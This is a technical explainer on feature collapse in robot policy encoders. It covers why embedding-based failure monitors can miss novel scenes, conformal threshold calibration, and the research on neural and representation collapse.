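# Feature Collapse and Distance Awareness in Robot Policy Encoders

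## What is feature collapse in a robot policy?

Feature collapse is a fault in which a neural network maps inputs unlike anything in its training data to the region of its internal representation that familiar inputs occupy. Researchers first described it in image classifiers. It matters in robotics because many runtime monitors, programs that track a robot at work and raise an alarm when something looks wrong, use that representation to estimate how unfamiliar a scene is. If feature collapse places an unfamiliar scene among familiar ones, these monitors don't raise an alarm.

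### The policy and its monitor

A robot policy is a learned function from observations (camera images, joint positions, sometimes a written instruction) to actions. Its encoder turns the observation into an embedding, typically a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its action head turns the embedding into motor commands and receives no other information about the scene. The action head often outputs a short sequence of commands, and the robot executes the first few before the policy computes a new sequence.

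Many policies learn by behaviour cloning. People steer the robot through the task, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces their recorded actions from the recorded observations. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a large model trained on images and text, adds an action head, and learns from robot data covering many tasks. VLAs fail often enough to need monitoring. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting VLA failures, reports success rates of up to 80–90% on tasks from training and of 30–60% on new ones.

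In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) build their monitor from successes alone because failures take too many forms to collect in advance. At each step, the monitor reduces the current situation to one number and compares it with a threshold. If the number measures how far the current embedding is from familiar ones, it is a density score.

The simplest density score is the distance from the current embedding to its nearest neighbour among the demonstrations. *Latent Policy Barrier* (2025), a method for steering a policy back towards its demonstrations, encodes every demonstrated observation once and then measures this distance during a rollout (one execution of the policy from start to end). In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot restock chips in a supermarket task. They fit a mixture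 of Gaussians to the familiar embeddings and measure the distance to the closest component, scaled by that component's spread (the Mahalanobis distance). They chose a mixture because a task usually has several good strategies, and a single Gaussian would mark the rarer ones as anomalies. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses a less direct score. It trains a network to match the output of a fixed random network on familiar inputs, with the policy's frozen encoder inside both. The score is the error between the two outputs, which should be larger where training supplied no examples.

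One reason to use the embedding rather than the image is that an image changes with every passing shadow. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* that a scene can look different without the policy failing in it. Sala Sisó and colleagues make a stronger case. Their score uses the encoder for the robot's own configuration, and they argue that policy training compresses "what can be ignored", so the policy will probably mishandle a state whose embedding is far from familiar ones. That may be true, but a state close to familiar ones can be considered safe only if training discarded nothing that a new scene could make important.

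### A spatula on the towel

Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps a novel input to the same region of embedding space as familiar inputs, so that neither the action head nor the monitor can tell them apart. Xu and colleagues tested policies that fold a red towel. In one condition, they crumpled the towel and placed a blue spatula, which appears in none of the demonstrations, to its right, and the robot usually failed. They did not test a flat towel with the spatula on top of it. If the encoder had learned to record only where the towel's edges are, it would give this scene the same embedding as a bare towel. The action head would then output the usual fold, and the arms would wrap the spatula in the towel or knock it off the table. The density score depends on the same embedding, so it would stay as low as it was for the demonstrations.

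When the spatula is back beside the towel, the same encoder does no harm, because the usual fold is the right one. People want a policy that generalises to ignore clutter. A collapse is therefore dangerous when the novelty calls for a different action, and nobody can tell from the embedding whether it does.

Failure on a novel input does not by itself show collapse. In another test, Xu and colleagues trained a spill-wiping policy on white and grey towels, then gave it a green one, and it typically failed. If the encoder had merged green towels with grey ones, the action head would have produced its grey-towel motions, which should have worked. If anything, the failure suggests that the embedding did distinguish the colour, though Xu and colleagues do not conclude this.

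Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues introduced the term "feature collapse" in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). They built an image classifier that expresses its uncertainty as the distance from an input's embedding to the nearest class centre. Their loss pulled training images towards the right centre but did not constrain where other images were embedded. Feature collapse occurs when out-of-distribution (OOD) data, inputs unlike the training data, are embedded among the familiar ones. They noted that this collapse can improve accuracy.

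*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, a 2021 follow-up by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, illustrates feature collapse with a picture of two clouds of training points in a plane. A grid of unrelated points surrounds the clouds, and one of those points is marked with a star. An unconstrained network squeezes the plane into a line, and the star ends up on top of the training data even though it started well away from both clouds.

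The same paper shows that high accuracy does not rule out feature collapse. One unconstrained model classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with 93.6% accuracy. But when its uncertainty was used to separate those photographs from pictures of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.498. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random novel case above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second model with the same type of encoder but a different training setup reached 0.876 at nearly the same accuracy, so collapse comes in degrees.

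Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, then linked the term to density scores fitted after training, the kind robot monitors generally use. They wanted the score to represent epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data. Such a score should be high for an input the model was not trained on and lower once that input joins the training set. Density in the embedding space behaves this way only if novel inputs fall outside dense regions. With two older network designs trained on handwritten digits, the densities of digits and clothing pictures overlapped. They separated with a newer design plus spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input.

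### Two other things called collapse

Robotics papers use similar terms for a different fault. *D2PPO* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise from a random start in small steps. It describes two grasping scenes that look almost the same but need different motions. The policy gives both scenes nearly identical features and produces the same action for both, so one of the grasps fails. In this fault, called representation collapse, the policy merges *training* inputs even though some of them need different actions. *DM1* (2025) defines it more loosely, as distinct observations mapping to similar embeddings, which would also include harmless merges. *MP1* (2025) calls the same fault "feature collapse", so a reader who searches for that phrase will find papers about both faults.

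Representation collapse lowers the success rate on the task the policy was trained for, because the policy cannot act differently in two scenes it represents identically. Feature collapse may not affect that success rate, because the problem doesn't arise when the policy is tested in familiar scenes.

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes neural collapse, a separate phenomenon, in three families of image classifiers trained on seven datasets long after training error had nearly reached zero. The embeddings of each class drew together until they nearly coincided with the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, moved toward equal lengths and equal, maximally wide angles (for C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C−1)). The last layer's weights lined up with those means,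 and the classifiers came to pick the class with the nearest mean. These results concern training inputs with class labels. A VLA that chooses each movement from a fixed set of bins does something comparable to classification, but the definition doesn't apply to an action head that outputs continuous values, because there are no classes.

None of the three faults implies another. The towel encoder has feature collapse, because it merges the spatula scene with the bare towel. But it separates any two demonstrations that need different folds, so it has no representation collapse, and its embeddings vary smoothly with the position of the cloth and form no clusters, so it has no neural collapse. An encoder could also have representation collapse without feature collapse, if it confused two of Zou and colleagues' grasps but still placed the view from a knocked camera far from everything familiar.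 Neural collapse and representation collapse have opposing effects, at least where each class stands for one action, because neural collapse merges inputs that need the same output and separates the rest, while representation collapse merges inputs that need different outputs.

Feature collapse is most easily confused with neural collapse, in which an encoder maps its training data to a few points. The evidence is mixed on whether such an encoder also maps everything else to those points. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) builds a detector on the observation that familiar features cluster while novel ones lie away from the clusters. *NECO* (2023) reports that the mean embedding of novel data tends to become orthogonal to the class means as training goes on. That would make novelty easier to detect, although some individual novel inputs could still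 lie inside a class's cluster even when their mean is orthogonal to every class mean.

However, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that a loss term that forces each class into a compact cluster made novelty detection worse, although its own detector normalises the length of embeddings, a step the paper describes as inducing early neural collapse. Clustering also doesn't reliably extend to new inputs of a familiar kind. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a standard network that clusters its training images but not its test images. How tightly training embeddings cluster is therefore a poor guide to where the embeddings of novel inputs will fall.

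### Setting the alarm threshold

A density score needs a cut-off. Xu and colleagues, Agia and colleagues, and *SAFE* all choose it by conformal calibration, a statistical procedure that requires only successful rollouts.

Suppose we set a monitor's alarm threshold using 19 successful rollouts. We give each rollout a single score, the highest value its density score reached at any moment, because the monitor checks hundreds of times per rollout and each check would otherwise be a separate chance for a false alarm. The threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, so a 20th successful rollout under the same conditions causes a false alarm only if its score is higher than all the others. If the 20 rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any outcome, each has the same chance of having the strictly highest score. At most one rollout can have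 it, and none does if there is a tie for the highest, so the chance that the 20th causes a false alarm is at most 1/20.

In general, with n rollouts and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the bound is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Agia and colleagues had ten successful rollouts to calibrate on for their test on a real robot that pushes a chair, so even a threshold at the highest score guarantees no better than 1/11, about 9%. The bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set of 19 can do worse than 1/20. The density model must be fitted to data other than the 19 rollouts. Otherwise, their scores come out too low and the new rollout is no longer exchangeable with them.

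Xu and colleagues refine the scheme with a threshold that changes over the course of the rollout. At each moment, it equals the average score of the successful rollouts at that moment plus a margin. The scheme still guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, a new successful rollout's score never crosses the threshold, where α is a rate the user picks.

This argument holds for any encoder, even the worst possible one, which outputs the same vector whatever the cameras show. All 19 scores and the threshold are then the same, and no later rollout can exceed the threshold. The false-alarm rate is zero, well within 1/20, but the monitor is useless because it also misses every failure.

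In a more realistic case, the encoder keeps familiar scenes apart and merges only the spatula scenes with bare-towel scenes. The 19 scores and the proof don't change, but the proof now also limits how often the monitor flags spatula rollouts. As long as these rollouts produce scores with the same distribution as familiar ones, they too are exchangeable with the calibration set, and the chance of an alarm on any one of them is at most 1/20. Out of 100 rollouts with a spatula on the towel, the monitor would flag at most five on average. The robot's mistake may eventually end the collapse and raise the score, because cloth bunched around a spatula has edges in places where no demonstration had them, but by then the fold has gone wrong.

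Agia and colleagues prove a bound on false alarms but state that their approach has no formal guarantee of detecting failures, which would require calibrating on failed rollouts too. In a simulated box-closing task, they calibrated a score on the policy encoder's embeddings to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Under familiar conditions, the resulting monitor passed 98% of the successful rollouts but caught only a quarter of the failures. Because these failures happened under familiar conditions, they are not evidence of feature collapse, but they show that a monitor can meet its false-alarm guarantee and still miss most failures.

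When Agia and colleagues changed the size and proportions of the box, the same score flagged every rollout, including the successful ones. The guarantee does not cover this case either, because successes with an altered box are not exchangeable with those in the calibration set. This is the opposite of feature collapse, since the embedding was too sensitive to the change.

When a score leaves the band, the monitor in *SAFE* declares a failure "with nominal confidence" 1 − α. The calibration bounds the chance of an alarm given a success. The phrase is easy to misread as the chance of a failure given an alarm, which also depends on how common failures are and how many of them the monitor catches. If the encoder hides every novel failure and the policy succeeds otherwise, all the alarms are false, but the calibration is still valid.

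### Why a better density model does not help

After an exact collapse, no score computed from the encoder's output can distinguish the collapsed scenes. Let h be the encoder and s any score. If h(spatula scene) = h(bare towel), then s(h(spatula scene)) = s(h(bare towel)), because s receives the same vector both times. Replacing a monitor's nearest-neighbour distance with a more powerful score, such as a larger density network, therefore won't help it distinguish the two scenes, and neither will more calibration data.

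Even partial overlap between the embeddings of novel and familiar scenes limits how well a detector can tell them apart. Suppose the two distributions of embeddings share 90% of their probability mass. A rule that looks at a single embedding and flags at most 5% of familiar scenes can then flag at most 15% of novel ones, because the probabilities the two distributions assign to any region differ by at most 10 percentage points. No score computed from a single embedding can have an AUROC above about 0.595.

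Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tried to measure this ceiling for image classifiers. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dog and cat embeddings overlapped heavily, and a Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. They also trained an "oracle" classifier on embeddings from four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a much larger and more varied set of photographs. The oracle was given labelled examples of both familiar and novel embeddings, which no real monitor has, but it still could not cleanly separate the harder novel sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because their oracle was linear and a curved boundary might have done better.

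However, when Li and colleagues kept only the directions of the embedding that best separated a given novel set from familiar data, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. The embeddings therefore contained differences that irrelevant variation had hidden from the ordinary score, so some apparent collapse is really the result of a badly chosen distance. For example, a novel scene may shift the embedding by only 0.01, which barely changes a plain Euclidean distance. If familiar embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.001 in that direction, though, the shift is ten standard deviations, and a score that rescales each direction by its spread will detect it. But Li and colleagues also show that the best directions for one kind of novelty are often poor for another, and nobody knows in advance which kind the robot will meet.

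## Why can training only for the task merge novel inputs with familiar ones?

Behaviour cloning penalises only wrong actions on the demonstrations. If two scenes require the same action, the encoder can give them the same embedding without raising the loss. If one of them never appears in the demonstrations, the loss does not directly constrain its embedding. Whether the encoder merges the two scenes depends on details of training, most of which can be shown in a model with two inputs.

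### A policy with two inputs

Suppose a policy receives two numbers, u and v. The first is the position of the towel's edge, and the correct action is simply u. The second is some other property of the scene. The model outputs w_u·u + w_v·v, and training adjusts the two weights to reduce the squared error

L = ½ E[(w_u·u + w_v·v − u)²],

where E is the average over the demonstrations. Gradient descent moves each weight in small steps against its gradient, which for w_v is (w_u − 1)·E[uv] + w_v·E[v²].

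Let v be the height of any object on the towel. The towel is bare in every demonstration, so v is always 0, both averages are 0, and w_v never receives a gradient. It keeps its random starting value, say 0.3. If somebody then puts a spatula on the towel, so that v = 2 while u = 1, the policy outputs 1.6 instead of 1. The policy reacts to the spatula, but in an arbitrary way.

Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. At 0.1% per step, w_v falls from 0.3 to about 0.11 after 1,000 steps and to 0.002 after 5,000. The other weight doesn't shrink away, because the error pushes it back towards 1. By then, the policy does almost exactly what it would do with a bare towel.

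Next, let v be the brightness of the room relative to its average, and let it vary independently of the towel. Then E[uv] is 0 and the gradient is w_v·E[v²]. Gradient descent drives w_v to 0 even without weight decay, because any response to brightness adds error on the demonstrations.

Finally, let v be the thickness of the towel, and suppose that thicker towels need a different motion, so that the correct action is u + 0.5v. Ignoring v now causes errors, so training moves w_v to 0.5 and holds it there. Ignoring the spatula would also cause errors during training if someone had demonstrated what to do about it.

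### Encoder or action head?

That model has no embedding for a monitor to read. We can add one by having the encoder output (u, b·v) and the action head add the first number to c times the second. The action is then u + bc·v, so bc replaces w_v.

When v is irrelevant, the loss is lowest at bc = 0. This happens if the encoder drops v (b = 0) or if the encoder passes v on but the action head gives it no weight (c = 0). The two policies give the same action for every input, but their density scores can differ. Suppose v was 0 in every demonstration and the spatula raises it to 2. For a familiar towel position, the embedding is then 2|b| away from its nearest neighbour among the demonstrations. If b = 0, that distance is 0 and the monitor doesn't flag the input.

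Training can end with or without collapse, depending on the random starting weights. In the brightness example, the part of the loss that depends on v is ½s²b²c², where s² = E[v²]. Its gradients are s²bc² for b and s²b²c for c, so with very small steps b² and c² shrink at the same rate and b² − c² stays constant. A network that starts at b = 0.5 and c = 0.3 ends at b = 0.4 and c = 0, while one that starts at b = 0.3 and c = 0.5 ends at b = 0 and c = 0.4. Both fit the demonstrations perfectly, but only the second has collapsed.

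In the spatula example, neither b nor c receives a gradient, so the encoder keeps its initial sensitivity to v unless weight decay removes it. Decay can be too weak to have much effect. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.000001, each step multiplies b by 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, and a million steps shrink it by 0.01%.

Squared error therefore allows collapse but doesn't require it. Unlike the toy encoder, a real continuous encoder has to merge some images, because a 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers and its embedding might contain 512. The loss is the same whichever images are merged, as long as those merged together share an action.

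Some training objectives reward merging inputs. In deep kernel learning, an encoder feeds a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training points. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that once such a model fits its data, further training can lower the loss mainly by reducing a complexity penalty, the log determinant of a matrix of similarities between training embeddings. For two embeddings with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², ignoring noise, and it falls to 0 as the embeddings converge. The encoder can therefore lower the loss by moving embeddings closer together. This argument does not apply to behaviour cloning with squared error, which has no such penalty.

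### The domain feature collapse theorem

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that supervised training on a single domain inevitably discards the information that identifies the domain. A domain here is a visual context that all the images share, such as being tissue slides. A policy trained in one kitchen arguably has a single domain too.

The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(z) is the average number of bits needed to specify z, and the mutual information I(x; z) is the number of bits that z reveals about x. The theorem assumes the following:

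- An image x consists of domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent of each other, and x_y alone determines the label y.
- The embedding z is a deterministic function of the image and is sufficient, meaning that it retains everything the image reveals about the label.
- Training finds the sufficient embedding that minimises I(x; z) − β·I(z; y). This "information bottleneck" loss charges for every bit kept about the image and gives credit, weighted by β, for every bit about the label.

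The proof shows that I(x_d; z) = 0. All sufficient embeddings contain the same amount of information about the label, so they differ in the objective only by the penalty on the bits they use. Because z is a function of x, that number of bits is H(z). With four equally likely labels, an encoder that outputs only the label uses 2 bits. An encoder that also records whether the picture is light or dark, which is independent of the label and equally likely to be either, uses 3 bits. The third bit adds no information about the label, so the encoder with the smallest penalty leaves it out.

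The theorem is mathematically sound, but behaviour cloning doesn't minimise the loss it uses. Squared error doesn't penalise extra information in the embedding. The toy policy that ended at b = 0.4 and c = 0 has the lowest possible error even though its encoder still passes on v. To apply the theorem to ordinary training, we have to assume that training compresses the embedding even without such a penalty, and continues until no unnecessary information is left. Yang and colleagues concede that full compression may not occur in practice.

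The proof counts bits as if every variable were discrete, which causes further trouble when actions are continuous. A deterministic encoder with continuous inputs and outputs generally transmits infinitely many bits, so the bottleneck loss cannot rank one such encoder above another. Rounding on a computer makes the count finite, but the count still does not measure distance. The embeddings (u, v) and (u, 0.0001v) carry almost the same information, but the second places every unusual v very close to the familiar ones. A density score based on plain distance would miss these unusual values even though the embedding still encodes them.

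The assumptions about labels also fit demonstrations badly. For example, one person folds a towel from the left and another from the right, so the scene does not determine the action. A generative policy learns the whole distribution of actions, so a sufficient embedding must keep anything that shifts this distribution. If the person who folds from the left always worked mornings, the daylight in the images predicts the action, so it is worth keeping and is no longer independent of the features that matter.

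There is also a gap that remains even if every premise holds, because the theorem measures information on the training distribution and collapse concerns inputs outside it. Suppose v varied between 0 and 1 in the demonstrations and the encoder outputs (u, max(0, v − 1)). On every demonstration the second number is 0, so the embedding reveals nothing about v and satisfies the theorem. For a novel scene with v = 2, the second number is 1, and a monitor can detect it. If v never varied in training at all, I(v; z) is 0 for every encoder, including one that copies its input. (Yang and colleagues exclude constant variables from their proofs, which leaves out the bare towel.)

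For encoders that compress only partly, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for any detector based on the information available to it. If half the scenes are novel and the embedding carries 0.1 bits about whether a scene is novel, every detector errs on at least 31% of scenes. Good detection proves that the embedding contains the information, but poor detection doesn't prove that it is missing, because the score may not use all of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the information directly.

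Their experiments include an example of this waste. They trained a classifier on images of colon tissue and tested it on images from eight unrelated datasets. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unrelated images, a score based on the classifier's confidence also wrongly flagged 53% of the tissue images on average. (The abstract gives this figure for handwritten digits alone, but the detailed results give 38% for them.) A nearest-neighbour score on the same network's embeddings flagged only 13%, so the embeddings still contained much of the information that the confidence score missed.

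The paper's most informative comparison uses DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained without labels on a wide variety of pictures. Before fine-tuning, a nearest-neighbour score on its embeddings separated images of other domains from those of the training domain with an average AUROC of 0.996 across ten single-domain datasets. Fine-tuning on the class labels lowered the average to 0.910. This drop is worrying for VLAs, since they also start from broadly pretrained encoders, but 0.910 is still far above the 0.5 that an embedding without any domain information would give.

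During the same fine-tuning, the AUROC for unseen classes *within* the domain rose from 0.651 to 0.758. A spatula on a towel is a new object in the usual kitchen, so it seems closer to this kind of novelty than to a satellite photo among tissue slides. Fine-tuning may therefore help with some of the cases a robot monitor needs to detect, although 0.758 is still poor.

A follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), makes the weaker claim that training gives "little gradient incentive" to preserve domain features. It illustrates this with a linear classifier trained with a penalty on large encoder weights. Any weight that responds to something other than the class adds to the penalty without improving classification, so the best encoder has none. This is the same setup as the toy policy with weight decay, and the result depends on the penalty in the same way.

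They also counted how many directions of a 2,048-dimensional embedding the training images effectively use. On six of eight datasets, the count was 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of classes. On the other two, whose classes were visually varied, it was about 13 and 62 times the number of classes. So the narrowest datasets produced embeddings with the fewest directions per class. Even on the six narrow datasets, in 28 of 30 train–test splits, images from other domains had more of their embedding outside the main class directions than familiar images did. The encoders therefore still responded to novelty, in directions where familiar images barely vary.

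Mahalanobis distance scales such directions up, so it did better than plain distance across the eight datasets. At thresholds that caught 95% of the images from other domains, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly flagged 35% of familiar images and the Mahalanobis score 26%. The same Mahalanobis score on DINOv2 without fine-tuning flagged 1%, so rescaling recovers only part of what the encoder lost in task training.

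### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal collapse

Researchers often illustrate feature collapse with the "two moons", two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained two networks on them, each with two hidden layers of 17 units. One also had a layer that compared each embedding with a set of learned reference points. Both networks reached about 99% accuracy, but in a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, the classes overlapped in the standard network and separated in the one with the extra layer. Franchi and colleagues conclude that feature collapse cannot be detected from test accuracy alone.

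The two toy policies with identical actions prove that conclusion. The demonstration is weaker evidence because it plots only familiar points from the two classes, so it doesn't show feature collapse in the sense used here. The classes can't have merged completely either, because the standard network's last layer still separates them with 99% accuracy from those embeddings.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the same crescents but mapped each model's uncertainty over the surrounding plane. An ordinary classifier had low uncertainty everywhere except along the boundary between the crescents. This can happen without collapse, because such a classifier grows more confident with distance from the boundary even if its encoder distorts nothing. Their second model, a Gaussian process on top of an unconstrained encoder, gives stronger evidence of collapse. It also had low uncertainty far from both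 crescents, even though a Gaussian process of this kind returns to high uncertainty away from its training embeddings. This suggests that the encoder had placed those distant points near familiar ones. With a constrained encoder, uncertainty rose away from the crescents, as it should.

A robot policy's low error on held-out demonstrations is not evidence against feature collapse, because those demonstrations show familiar scenes. Detecting collapse requires giving the encoder novel inputs and checking where their embeddings fall relative to those of familiar inputs.

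### From neural collapse to feature collapse

Under the bottleneck argument, the embedding that keeps the least information about the input while still determining the label has exactly one value per label, so all variation within a class disappears. Neural collapse, in which a classifier's training embeddings cluster tightly around their class means, comes close to this. Yang and colleagues describe it as the extreme case of the flattening they measured, and call it catastrophic for novelty detection because the encoder erases the directions that would reveal a new domain.

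Clustering alone doesn't imply that novel inputs merge with familiar ones, because the encoder may map novel inputs away from the clusters. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional embedding so that they could plot it directly. Pictures of house numbers, which the classifier had never seen, gathered near the origin. Ding and colleagues call this a collapse too, although most of the familiar photographs lay further out. With a full-sized embedding and the usual classification loss, a nearest-neighbour score separated the same two datasets with an AUROC of 0.927.

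Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, treat neural collapse as a warning sign for feature collapse, which they describe as related but distinct. At each layer of a trained classifier, they divide the variance within classes by the total variance. They consider a layer collapsed if this ratio is below 0.2, and look for the layer that best separates the classes among the rest. Novelty detection from such layers matched or beat methods that require retraining, so earlier layers can retain differences that later ones lose. A robot monitor might also benefit from using an earlier layer. However, the ratio is computed only from familiar images, so it cannot confirm that a layer keeps novel images separate from them.

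Neural collapse has a counterpart in policies with continuous actions, even though they have no classes. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks with squared error on six datasets. Three contained expert control of simulated robots, two human driving in a simulator, and one faces labelled by age. In each, the last-layer embeddings of the training inputs flattened onto a subspace with as many dimensions as the output, between one and three. For example, a driving network that predicts speed and steering angle ends up with embeddings close to a plane, however many numbers each embedding contains. The flattening did not occur without weight decay, but a small amount of weight decay was enough to produce it. Their theoretical model, which lets the embeddings vary freely, gives the same result.

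Policy encoders, like classifiers, lose variation unrelated to the output, but their embeddings don't form clusters as a classifier's do. Classes leave gaps between them, so a monitor can flag a novel input that falls into a gap. Continuous actions can fill the subspace without gaps, so a novel scene that lands between two familiar ones gets an intermediate action and an ordinary density score. In a classifier like Ding and colleagues', the origin also lies apart from most familiar embeddings. If a policy's actions range from left to right through zero, the origin may be in the middle of the familiar embeddings, and an encoder that barely responds to a strange scene would place the scene there.

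Test error may also be a better sign of flattening in regression than in classification. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that stronger flattening goes with higher test error, whereas neural collapse tends to help classifiers generalise. Severe flattening could therefore raise the error on held-out demonstrations, though that error would not show where the encoder places novel inputs.

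It is unclear how much of this applies to current robot policies. Many predict a sequence of commands at once, and 16 commands for seven joints make 112 outputs, so the embeddings could flatten completely and still vary in up to 112 directions. Andriopoulos and colleagues also studied the last layer before a linear output, while a monitor usually reads the encoder, which comes earlier in the network. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) defines collapse for individual layers. In a collapsed layer, variation unrelated to the target is small, and a linear map is enough to predict the target. An encoder that met these conditions would give the monitor little information beyond the action, but whether behaviour-cloned encoders flatten or cluster like this has to be measured.

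The analogy is even weaker for diffusion policies. The action head receives a noisy action and a noise level together with the embedding, and learns to predict the noise. Its last-layer features therefore change with every draw of noise, even when the scene stays the same. The regression result also assumes that the output is a linear function of the scene's embedding, which is not true of this action head. The point about the toy policy's encoder and action head still applies, because two scenes with the same distribution of correct actions can share an embedding without increasing the loss.

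## Do trained robot policies show feature collapse?

Current evidence points to partial collapse at most. In a detailed test of one VLA, nearly every change to the camera images was as easy to detect after the policy mixed its inputs as before. Detection worsened most clearly for a false report of the robot's gripper position, but the monitor, rather than the policy, probably caused part of that decline. Researchers have also found clustered training embeddings and weak embedding-based monitors in robotics, but neither finding shows where an encoder places novel inputs.

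### What would count as direct evidence?

The most direct test uses pairs of inputs that differ in one known way. For example, a towel can be photographed with and without a spatula on it, keeping everything else the same, and the two photos compared before and after encoding. Pixel and embedding distances have different units, so each must first be divided by the typical distance between neighbouring familiar scenes in the same space. If the spatula changes the pixels by 3 times that typical distance but the embedding by only 0.2 times, the encoder has shrunk a clear difference to less than the ordinary variation between familiar scenes.

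AUROC has no units either, so fitting the same density score separately to the inputs and the embeddings gives a similar comparison. Pixels make a poor baseline, though, because a shadow can change more of them than a spatula does, so a score may do badly on the raw image and well on the embedding. The test works better on low-dimensional inputs such as joint positions.

The network may have merged the two pictures even before task training, for instance because it shrinks every image before processing it, so even a clear loss would not prove that task training caused it. Running the same pairs through the network before task training would show whether it had. Yang and colleagues compared DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning in this way, but on image classification.

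Another approach measures how strongly the embedding responds to small changes in the input. The Jacobian J is the matrix of the encoder's partial derivatives. A small input change d moves the embedding by approximately J·d, and the singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular input directions. Most of these factors are zero even in an encoder that works well, because an embedding has far fewer numbers than an image. The useful quantity is therefore ‖J·d‖/‖d‖ for a direction d that matters, such as a slight shift of the gripper.

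The Jacobian also describes the encoder only near one input. For example, the function max(0, v − 1) is flat around v = 0, but its output changes once v rises above 1. The function sin(2πv) is steep at v = 0, yet it gives the same output at v = 0 and v = 1. An encoder could therefore be very sensitive around every familiar scene and still give a distant scene the same features as a familiar one. Adding a spatula to a bare towel is more than a small change in the input, so the Jacobian at the bare towel is weak evidence about how the encoder will represent the scene with the spatula.

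A probe is a small model trained to predict the changed variable from the embedding. For example, with 200 spatula scenes and 200 bare-towel scenes, one could train a linear classifier on half of the embeddings and test it on the other half. High test accuracy would rule out an exact collapse. In at least one case, an ordinary policy's features still encoded the table's colour.

A successful probe does not mean that a density score would detect the change, because the probe is trained on examples of the change and can amplify a difference too small to affect an ordinary distance. A failed probe may be too weak. If the probe and the density score both fail on the trained encoder, but the same probe works on the encoder before training, then training probably removed the information. If the probe works and the density score fails, the monitor needs a better distance.

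### Training scenes cluster by what the robot has to do

In *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) studied where behaviour-cloned policies place their training images in latent space, to find out whether something like neural collapse also happens in control.

Their simplest task was Lunar Lander, in which a policy controls a simulated spacecraft using four possible commands, each of which can be treated as a class. They cloned a policy from 500 demonstrations by an expert trained with reinforcement learning, and the cloned policy's embeddings clustered by command.

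The other two tasks are planar pushing, in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline, and block stacking, in which it places one block on another. Their actions are continuous, so they have no obvious classes. Qi and colleagues first used an algorithm to sort the demonstrated pushes into five groups of similar actions, but the embeddings didn't cluster by these groups. They then conjectured that the encoder mainly represents where the block has to go. The target's position and angle relative to the block are three numbers, (x, y, θ), and their signs give 2³ = 8 classes. One class, for instance, contains the images in which the block has to move left and down and turn clockwise. They also classified each image by how the demonstrator's next push moved the block, which gave similar results but looser clusters.

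Their main measure compares the spread within two classes to the distance between them:

CDNV = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

where μ is the mean embedding of a class and σ² is the average squared distance of its members from that mean. Qi and colleagues averaged this over all pairs of classes. They also measured how much the class means differ in length, and how much the cosines between them vary. All three measures are zero in a complete neural collapse.

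In planar pushing and block stacking, all three fell as training went on. They also fell in poorly performing pushing policies with a different kind of action head, so clustering alone does not indicate a good policy.

The measures can be low even without clusters. Suppose an encoder outputs x, y and θ, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Its embeddings fill a cube with no gaps. But the eight class means all have the same length, so the measure of variation in their lengths is exactly 0, and the average CDNV is only about 0.17. Only the standard deviation of the cosines differs much from that of a collapsed encoder, at about 0.47 instead of 0.

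The embeddings also do not appear to have shrunk to eight points. When Qi and colleagues divided the poses into 64 or 216 smaller classes, the embeddings still clustered, though slightly less strongly. If each of the eight original classes had become a single point, the smaller classes inside it would have had identical means and a very large CDNV. A working policy needs differences within each original class, because two blocks in the same class may need pushes of different lengths.

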